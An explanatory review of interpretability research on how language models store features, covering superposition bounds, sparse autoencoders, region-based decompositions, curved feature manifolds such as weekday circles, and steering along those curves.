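In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum Az, where the columns of A are feature directions and z lists the features' strengths. Linear accessibility also requires a matrix B of linear probes such that, for every z with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1, each entry of BᵀAz is within ε of the corresponding entry of z.

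If any decoder is allowed, a classical result from compressed sensing says that about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store m features and recover them exactly. The decoder searches for the list z with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation. A linear probe can't carry out such a search. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that

d = O(k² log m / ε²) is enough, and d = Ω((k²/log k)·log(m/k)) is necessary for fixed ε

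(O and Ω mean "at most" and "at least", ignoring constant factors.) The number of dimensions needed to read features linearly therefore grows almost quadratically with the number of features present at once. The number of features stored, m, can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because m appears only inside a logarithm.

The proof that this many dimensions are enough uses random directions, with each feature's direction as its own probe. If every cosine between two directions is below ε/k, then the k features present can disturb a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. For a million features with 20 present at once and ε = 0.5, the formula in the proof gives about 88,000 dimensions.

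The lower bound uses the fact that BᵀA has rank at most d. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and very small numbers elsewhere must have high rank, so if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so the guarantee fails for a text containing those k features.

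The earlier estimate needed only 2,048 dimensions for the same million features because it allowed for typical combinations instead of the worst one. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that for any fixed set of k active features, on the order of k·log m dimensions are enough with high probability. A rough calculation gives the same scaling. The largest of m random readings is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero, and keeping it below ε requires

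d ≥ 2k·ln(m)/ε²

which is about 2,200 dimensions in the example. The typical case is probably the more relevant one for a language model, although the features in a text are not a random selection. A text about a cat is also likely to mention fur and pets, so a model would need to keep those directions well apart, as the toy networks did with features that occurred together.

Linear probes can work even when feature directions overlap, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier, and Garg and colleagues construct a much more extreme case. They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_i and add two more unit vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every c_i. Feature i has the direction c_i + 3a* and the probe c_i + 3b*. Any two features then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe, but the probes still work because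 the 3a* and 3b* parts hardly affect the dot products between features and probes. But if all the directions and probes have length close to 1, accurate readout requires different features to be nearly perpendicular.

### Computing takes more room than storing

A layer with 8,000 neurons can apply only 8,000 linear probes at once, so it can't read out a million features separately. It also has to compute new features, such as "French and about a woman", from the ones it receives.

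*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how shared neurons can compute the AND of every pair of features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, which are all 0 or 1, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are present. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons connected to both A and B. If A and B are present, each of these neurons gives at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only A is present, they all give 0. If A and C are present, only the few that are also connected to C give 1, so the average stays low.

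For n features in superposition, with a fixed number present at once, this takes roughly √n neurons up to logarithmic factors, even though there are about n²/2 pairs. The logarithmic factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues note that the bound for a related construction, in which each input has its own neuron, contains the eighth power of log n, which is about 25 billion for a million features. These results describe how the number of neurons grows with n, but they don't give the number a practical network would need.

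Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for computation in superposition. They consider an architecture whose parameters must be able to specify any ordering of m′ AND outputs. A million outputs can appear in 1,000,000! orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At one bit per parameter, those bits would fill a 4,300 × 4,300 matrix. In general, the network needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and, with a fixed number of layers, √(m′ log m′) neurons. Storing the outputs without computing them can take as few as log m′ dimensions. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches the lower bound.

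The lower bound doesn't contradict the construction for all pairs, because a network built for one fixed set of outputs doesn't need parameters to specify that set. The bound also doesn't set a minimum number of parameters for computing any particular function. But it suggests that the number of parameters constrains what a model can compute more than the width of its activations does.

It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that this network had a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the task also accidentally mixed the features linearly. When they removed the mixing, the network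 lost its advantage.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without mixing. With squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned to share neurons between features, using 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons for each. Language models are trained on neither loss, so it is still unclear which result applies better to them.

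Overlapping features also make a network's weights harder to interpret. A weight that connects two features may be useful or just a by-product of overlap with other features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central issue for anyone who wants to use weights to explain how a model behaves in general, not just on one prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test

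If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it should be possible to recover those directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt this. A typical SAE computes

z = ReLU(Eh + c) and ĥ = Dz + b

and trains E, D, b and c to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total strength in z. The columns of D are the dictionary of directions. The method assumes that each feature has a single direction, that few features are present at once, and that everything needed to identify a feature is in one layer. A curved feature would break the first assumption.

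Peng and colleagues proved that the true directions form the most economical dictionary if texts combine features in enough ways, but training may not find that dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A third kind recovered 99.9% in a similar test. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Since an SAE can miss nearly all of them, its failure to find a feature is also poor evidence that the feature doesn't exist.

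On real activations, larger dictionaries reduce the error but don't seem to eliminate it. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance, for a dictionary with n directions, with the formula

0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 directions, 22% for about a million, and 18.6% when extrapolated to an infinite dictionary. If activations were exactly sparse sums of directions, a large enough dictionary with ideal training would reduce the error to zero. The remaining error could come from curved features, a component that isn't sparse, or training problems such as the penalty shrinking every strength. Other evidence favours some sparse structure. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell much faster with dictionary size on GPT-2 Small activations than on random Gaussian data of the same dimension, with exponents of −0.26 and −0.04.

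### Split and missing features

Larger SAEs often replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. Some of the narrower features may be real, but the training objective can also reward splits that don't match any structure in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an example with data drawn from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 directions scored better on the SAE objective than the best dictionary of two directions.

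The penalty can also make a feature inactive on inputs where it should be active. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word short" have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, each of length 1, and the activation for "short" is w₁ + w₂. A faithful dictionary uses both directions with strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A dictionary that stores w₁ + w₂ as a single direction reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1, but its "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that identified words starting with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81) but was likewise inactive on "short".

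The gap in that example comes from the SAE's training objective. Superposition plays no part in it, because the directions are perpendicular, so the gap is not evidence against superposition in the model.

### SAEs with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or dictionary stays frozen at its random starting values, or whose dictionary can move only slightly. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores, where higher is better:

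| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Frozen or nearly frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Best single feature used as a probe | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about an entity | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gap grew to between 3% and 8% when the probe could use five features. Makelov and colleagues found that a frozen dictionary did much worse than trained ones on another task, which tests control over how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to complete a sentence.

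High interpretability scores are less surprising given how easily people find patterns. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. They found a pattern for 80% of individual coordinates and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Any direction groups similar sentences to some extent, so a convincing description doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

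A stricter control randomises the language model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used this control, and its title states the result. But measures based on known facts can distinguish the two. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features from a transformer trained on chess games to reconstruct the board. The reconstruction scored 0.85 with the trained model and 0.01 with a random one, so the features captured information the model had learned. They missed some of it, since linear probes scored 0.98.

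These controls make interpretable SAE features much weaker evidence for superposition, since random directions can also look interpretable. The controls test SAEs and the methods used to score them, so they don't refute superposition itself. The chess result is better evidence that SAEs find something the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

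### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop the assumption that one set of directions applies everywhere. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides activation space into overlapping regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. An activation h in region k has the form

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

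where μ_k is the centre and the ten columns of W_k span a local subspace. Training adjusts the centres, subspaces and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

One region in Llama covers the word "National" in various contexts. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "Museum" and "Association" more likely, while moving it along one of the region's local directions makes "League" and "Football" more likely. Another region covers film and book genres. Broader concepts often span several neighbouring regions, such as separate ones for happiness and surprise.

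Shafran and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark that tests whether each can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. Researchers replace that part with the corresponding part from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Three of the four variables are facts about a place, and the fourth is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS, the strongest method, learns its directions from labelled examples. SAEs and MFAs use labels only to choose among parts they have already found.

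| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
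| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFAs beat the SAEs on all eight tasks, by about 4 to 15 points. The comparison may overstate their advantage, because Shafran and colleagues trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples but took the SAE scores from the benchmark's publication. When they used only the centres in Gemma, the scores for the three facts barely changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The region an activation lies in therefore seems to encode the facts about a place, while the answer's position depends on where the activation lies within its region.

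Steering towards a centre also worked better than adding an SAE direction in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. The score combined fluency with how well the text matched the intended concept. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method. Increasing the number of regions did not consistently improve results.

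These results don't rule out superposition, because sums of directions can also produce clusters. If a strong feature for "National" is either present or absent, the activations that contain it will form a separate group. The two models differ more clearly when features combine freely. Twenty independent features, each present or absent, have about a million combinations. A dictionary can describe them all with 20 directions, but they vary in 20 dimensions, too many for one region with a ten-dimensional subspace. An MFA would need many regions, and nothing in training would lead it to place one at a combination missing from the data. Comparing how well the two methods reconstruct activations for new combinations of features that appeared in training would therefore be a more direct test than either benchmark.

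## When is a concept represented by a curve, and does the model use the curve?

The points for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, which a dictionary of directions or a set of regions would leave out. Some other concepts trace curves or surfaces. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold if the value of one concept varies smoothly along it. Plotting one is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that it is more than a few one-dimensional features plotted together and that the model uses it in its computation.

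### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, treat a feature as a function that gives each relevant input a list of d numbers. They call the feature reducible if one can rotate and shift this d-dimensional space so that its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
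- The inputs fall into two groups that never overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them. Their example is the breed of a dog with a separate direction for each breed, since only one breed applies at a time.

A full circle is irreducible. On the circle x² + y² = 1, knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y, so the coordinates aren't independent, and this remains true however the circle is rotated. No straight line contains more than two of its points either. Seven fixed points on the circle are a borderline case, because a line through two of them already splits off a one-dimensional group. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores to measure degrees of reducibility. One is the amount of information that two parts of the representation share at the rotation that minimizes it, and the other is the fraction of points that fits into a thin band around a line or plane.

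Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE directions that had high cosine similarity with each other. SAE training penalizes each active direction, so an SAE tends to cover a circle with many directions, only one or two of which are active at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles, and they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other groups they could interpret.

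### Linear without being one-dimensional

The circle of weekdays contradicts the claim that every feature has a single direction, but not everything people mean by "linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed up two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other, which Olah considers much deeper, is that features add together and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one:

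h = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Here a₁ is the strength of the first feature and u₁ is a point on its manifold. A one-dimensional feature has only one possible value of u, while those of the weekday feature form a circle. Scaling the circle up and down gives a cone, which is how Engels and colleagues describe the weekday shape in GPT-2.

If we fix u at Tuesday, only the strength can vary, so Tuesday still has a direction that we can read with a probe or add as a steering vector. The success of these methods is therefore evidence that features add and scale, but not that they are one-dimensional.

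Olah also asked when a circle of weekdays should count as one feature instead of seven. One sign would be that "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the late version towards the next.

### Calculating with the circle

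To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 equivalent questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

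For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the activation at "Monday" to a circle with the days equally spaced. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the point's angle determined which day the model treated as the starting day.

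The plane they had found by grouping SAE directions also worked. At layer 8, its effect was somewhat weaker than that of a plane fitted to the task (the average logit difference was −2.01 against −2.58, where lower means a stronger switch). Applied unchanged at layer 6, it still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the circle is part of the model and not an artifact of the fitting procedure.

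### A curve for counting characters

In fixed-width text, each line has a maximum length, such as 50 characters. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters in the line, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. The probe can still read the count because the curve advances steadily in one direction as it twists, like a spiral staircase. Ten sparse features cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with wider ranges at higher counts.

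Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is resolution. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need activations of very different lengths, and the model's rescaling steps remove most differences in length. A curve can separate neighbouring counts while keeping the lengths similar.

The second is that a curve makes comparison easier. If an attention head received the count i and the line width k as single numbers, it could only compute a multiple of i × k, which has no peak where the two are nearly equal. Suppose instead that they lie on a circle at the angles θ_i and θ_k. A head can rotate the count by a fixed angle δ, and the dot product is then

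cos(θ_i + δ − θ_k)

which is highest when the width is ahead of the count by δ. Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do something similar with the six-dimensional curve. Before a head's query and key matrices, the vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After them, the cosine is close to 1 where the count is slightly below the width. The exact cosine depends on the head's coordinates, but the offset at which the dot product peaks doesn't. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several with different offsets.

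Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace increased the model's errors substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break. Together, the change in behaviour and the mechanism in the weights are stronger evidence that the model uses the curve than a probe score is.

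In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found no coherent curve for the size of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, they report clean one-dimensional manifolds, but one principal component accounts for over 90% of the variance, so the averages lie close to a straight line. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 is the main outlier. Bassi and Tomar also replaced the subspaces they found, but they measured only whether a probe could still read the value, so their test doesn't show that the models use these shapes.

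### Finding a curve among overlapping features

An average over texts from 1975 reveals the position of 1975 only if other properties average out. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes an activation as

x = φ(z) + η

where φ(z) is the point for the value z (such as a year) and η is the contribution of everything else, which Modell assumes is independent of z.

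An ordinary probe tries to predict z itself. Modell's method searches for whichever smooth function f(z) a linear probe can predict best:

minimise the average of (f(z) − w·x − b)²

with f scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It then finds the next-best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression finds the direction u in which each function appears in the activations, which gives the curve φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …. If the concept lay on a straight line, there would be only one such function.

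Modell applied this to 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. Half were used to fit the curve and half to test it. The best-predicted function was almost the release year, but the probe could also predict several others, and together they roughly separated the decades. For American places, many of the functions picked out individual states. The method needs a lot of labelled data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

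Adding the vector for a chosen year to a title's activation made Llama more likely to give a release date near that year. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had disappeared by layer 20. But Modell multiplied each vector by 100, and φ(z) is already as large as the year's contribution to a typical activation, so the steered activations must have been far from the curve. The experiment shows that the directions to different years affect the model's output, but not that an activation has to stay on the curve.

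### A sphere of stars

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, report what they believe is the first irreducible curved manifold with more than one dimension. They gave seven open models 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then predicted each object's position on a sphere using a linear map from the top principal components, fitted only to the other objects.

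In six of the seven models, the best predictions explained up to 65–85% of the variance, with median errors down to 12–21 degrees. For comparison, random guesses would typically be 90 degrees off, and a constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign in the top eight components of the seam that a flat star chart would have, where neighbouring stars end up on opposite edges.

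Nobody has tested whether the models use this sphere. The sphere nearly vanished from the top eight components on general prompts such as "the temperature of X is". When the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, could reason before answering, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions, although its sphere was the hardest to read. Part of the sphere may reflect the upcoming answer, because the prompts ask for neighbours and nearby stars share many neighbours.

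### Steering along the curve

If a model uses a curve, steering should perhaps follow it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The experiment had four steps:

1. They collected the activation at the last position of each question at layer 28, reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged the activations that shared a right answer.
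2. They fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through these averages.
3. They averaged the output probabilities in the same way and fitted a second curve to them. For weekdays, each output has eight entries: one for each day and one for all other tokens together.
4. They moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line, and recorded the outputs on 16 prompts.

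They measured distances between outputs with the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. For small steps, this distance is proportional to length in the Fisher metric.

Steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps teleportation. The table gives their three measurements, with the result for the curve first and the result for the straight line second.

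| Task | Correlation of distances in activations with distances in outputs | Departure from natural outputs (lower is better) | Reverse test, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The middle column gives the distance −log Σ √(p_i q_i) between each output p and the nearest point q on the output curve, summed over the 50 steps. The straight weekday path departs from the curve by an average of about 0.02 per step, which is a 98% overlap with a natural output, so its unnatural outputs must be either mild or brief. The average departure for ages is much larger, at 0.27 per step.

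Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation when steering along the straight path, but when steering along the curved path they replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the curved path's advantage could come from keeping that remainder. Running the straight path within the same 64 components would show whether it does.

They also tried a two-dimensional case, assigning 25 unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and giving the model a random walk of 2,048 words on it. Distances along a surface fitted to the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances in the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one, and moving along the other coordinate did the reverse.

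### Why a straight path skips days

On a circle of seven days, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only cos(77°) = 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day has a strong signal.

In a made-up example, each day's logit is 10 times the dot product of the activation with that day's point on a circle of radius 1, and all unrelated words together have a constant logit of 3.

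| Activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Halfway along the circle | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Halfway along the straight line | 4% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 52% |

The logits of the days shrink near the centre, so unrelated words overtake them even though their own logits don't change. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a web demonstration of the weekday experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows this effect in the real model. The straight line also passes quickly through the days in between. Tuesday and Wednesday are each the nearest day for only 14% of its length, compared with a third of the path along the circle.

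However, the output could also jump if the days didn't lie on a circle. If the seven averages were all perpendicular to each other, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would have no component towards Tuesday, so the output would skip Tuesday. The real averages vary in more than two dimensions, so both effects may contribute to the jumps.

### Flat, density and pullback paths

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the choice between paths as a choice of metric. A metric G gives a path π(t) the length

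∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

and steering follows the shortest path between two points. They compare three metrics:

- **Flat:** G = I, the identity matrix. Every step costs its Euclidean length, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- **Density:** G = I/(αρ(h) + β), where ρ(h) is high where natural activations are common and α and β are positive constants. Steps through empty regions cost more, so the shortest path stays near the data. In the experiments, the fitted spline stands in for this path.
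- **Pullback:** G = JᵀgJ + εI, where J is the rate at which the outputs change with the activation, g measures distance along the curve of natural outputs, and ε is a small constant. A step costs as much as the change it causes in the output.

The pullback metric resembles the pullback Fisher metric but serves a different goal. Dual steering from Monday to Thursday would try to leave the probabilities of Tuesday and Wednesday unchanged, and would count any rise in them as an off-target effect. Manifold steering is meant to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday because the model's natural outputs do. The shortest Hellinger path between "certainly Monday" and "certainly Thursday" mixes only those two days, so a metric on outputs doesn't produce the ordered path by itself. The ordered path comes from the restriction to natural outputs. Whether that restriction is desirable depends on the purpose,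 since someone correcting a wrong date has no use for the days in between.

The last column of the results table shows how closely the density and pullback paths agree. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, started from a straight line in activation space, and adjusted the activations until the outputs matched the chosen path. They then measured how closely the adjusted activations followed the activation curve. For weekdays the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

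This is the most informative of the three measurements, since many different activations could give the same outputs. But the agreement is only partial, especially for ages, where the R² was 0.47. In three of the four tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues also added a small penalty to keep the search away from unusually long activations, so the outputs don't determine the activation curve on their own.

Layer 28 also comes late in a 32-layer model. Only four layers remain to turn activations at the answer position into outputs, so a match between the two is less surprising than it would be in the middle of the network. The experiment doesn't show whether a curve at layer 12 would match as well.

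### How much does the fitting guarantee?

Random points could also produce the correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages, which look like the strongest results. Suppose the average activations for the ages 10 to 100 were 91 random points in 64 dimensions. All pairs would be roughly the same distance D apart. A curve through them in order of age would have a length of about D between neighbours, so the distance along it between the ages i and j would be roughly proportional to |i − j|. The same would hold for the outputs if each put most of its probability on its own age. The two sets of distances along the curves would correlate almost perfectly, while the straight-line distances would show almost no correlation.

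The real straight-line correlation for ages is 0.36, so the activations contain some order. But the contrast between 0.999 and 0.36 isn't evidence for a smooth curve, because the curve was made to pass through the points in the order of their labels. Repeating the fit with shuffled labels would show how much of the correlation remains. The weekday and month results are more convincing in this respect, since their order came from the angles of the averages in the first two principal components.

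The labels also help the steering, because the fitted curve passes through the average activation for every value in between, where the model should give roughly its usual outputs. The path from age 36 to 91 has 54 such averages for 50 steps. The path from Monday to Thursday has only two, so most of its steps test points away from the averages used to fit the curve. Steering along short straight lines through the same averages would separate the benefit of curvature from the benefit of passing through the averages. Fitting the curve to every second age would show whether the model produces the missing ages along the way.

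Wurgaft and colleagues also report close agreement in a small video model that predicts the motion of a car on a hill, with correlations of 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. But they computed the "output" probabilities there from the distances between activations and points on the activation curve, so the method itself produced much of the agreement.

For the language tasks, the measure of naturalness covers only the next token and combines the probabilities of all unrelated words into one entry. It shows whether unrelated words gained probability, but not which ones did or how the rest of the response changed. It also requires a concept whose values are possible answers.

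### Traits without a calendar

Most concepts people want to steer, such as refusal or sycophancy, have no ordered list of values. Often there are only two sets of examples, with and without the trait, and the average activations of the two sets don't determine how a curve between them should bend. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) derives a curved path from two sets of examples by using the spread of activations within them. The method maps activations into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, keeps the main directions of variation there, and adds the difference between the two sets' averages. It then maps the result approximately back to activation space and restores the part of the activation that the mapping lost. A straight step in the new space becomes a step in activation space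 whose size and direction depend on the starting point.

They compared this with a difference of means on two small models. The first four rows below show the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a multiple-choice question. The last four show the rise in the score, out of 100, that a judge model gave to free text.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B: Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight |
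|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free text, it won three, tied one and lost four, including a large loss on rudeness in Llama. These scores measure how strongly each method produced the trait, not whether the intermediate outputs were natural, so they don't test the central claim of manifold steering.

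They also don't show that curvature explains the wins. To support that explanation, Raval and colleagues train a second network to compress activations into a few coordinates. They then divide the distance between two points along the learned manifold by the straight-line distance between the compressed points, and treat ratios far from 1 as evidence that the space isn't flat. But if the network shrank a flat space to one third of its size, every ratio would be 3. Measuring both distances in activation space would avoid this problem. A method that adapts each step to its starting point could also win for reasons unrelated to a feature manifold. For example, the examples might form several clusters that need different directions, and Raval and colleagues found such clusters in the corrigibility data.

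Straight directions can also work for fairly abstract concepts. According to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from differences of means, and steering with them changed the model's choices between fixed options. Each emotion's direction could still point to one place on a larger curved surface, as Tuesday's does on the circle of weekdays. Testing whether the surface matters would require steering from one emotion to another both in a straight line and along the surface, then comparing whole responses.

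## Why does training produce lines, circles and curves?

During training, language models come to arrange the months in a circle and give French its own direction, though nobody designs them to. Researchers have traced these shapes to three sources: the objective (predicting the next token), the architecture (which multiplies activations by matrices) and the data (which words occur near which others). The objective and architecture mainly explain why a feature might lie along a straight direction. So far, only theories based on the data have predicted which concepts form circles and curves.

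### What next-token prediction rewards

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simplified model of text. A set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", determines each next token, and every combination of values has its own token. A context settles only some of the concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but not "female", so the next token is "king" or "queen".

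Let λ and γ again be the context and token vectors, and suppose that the log-odds of the female word over the male word are the same number k in every context that leaves gender open:

λ·(γ_queen − γ_king) = λ·(γ_woman − γ_man) = k

The two word-pair differences then have the same dot product with every such λ, so their projections onto the subspace spanned by these context vectors must be identical. The argument doesn't determine their components orthogonal to that subspace.

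Equal log-odds are a strong assumption. They follow if gender is independent of every other concept, but in real text the odds differ between a sentence about a nurse and one about a bishop. The assumption also covers cases where the training data don't determine the odds. For example, the simplified model gives both "man" and "woman" a probability of zero after "The ruler of a kingdom is a".

Jiang and colleagues' second argument doesn't need equal odds. Let λ_F and λ_M be contexts that settle the gender as female and male. The wrong word should then have a probability of zero, which a softmax can approach only if the difference between the logits keeps growing. For a word pair with difference v (female minus male), the relevant part of the loss is roughly

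exp(−v·λ_F) + exp(v·λ_M)

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of λ_F to v and subtracts a positive multiple of λ_M. Since v grows without limit, these updates eventually outweigh its starting value, and the differences for all word pairs converge to the same direction. If the context vectors are also trained, and start out perpendicular and equal in length, λ_F − λ_M converges to that direction too. This may be why ordinary Euclidean angles are somewhat informative in LLaMA-2, even though the output equation alone gives them no meaning.

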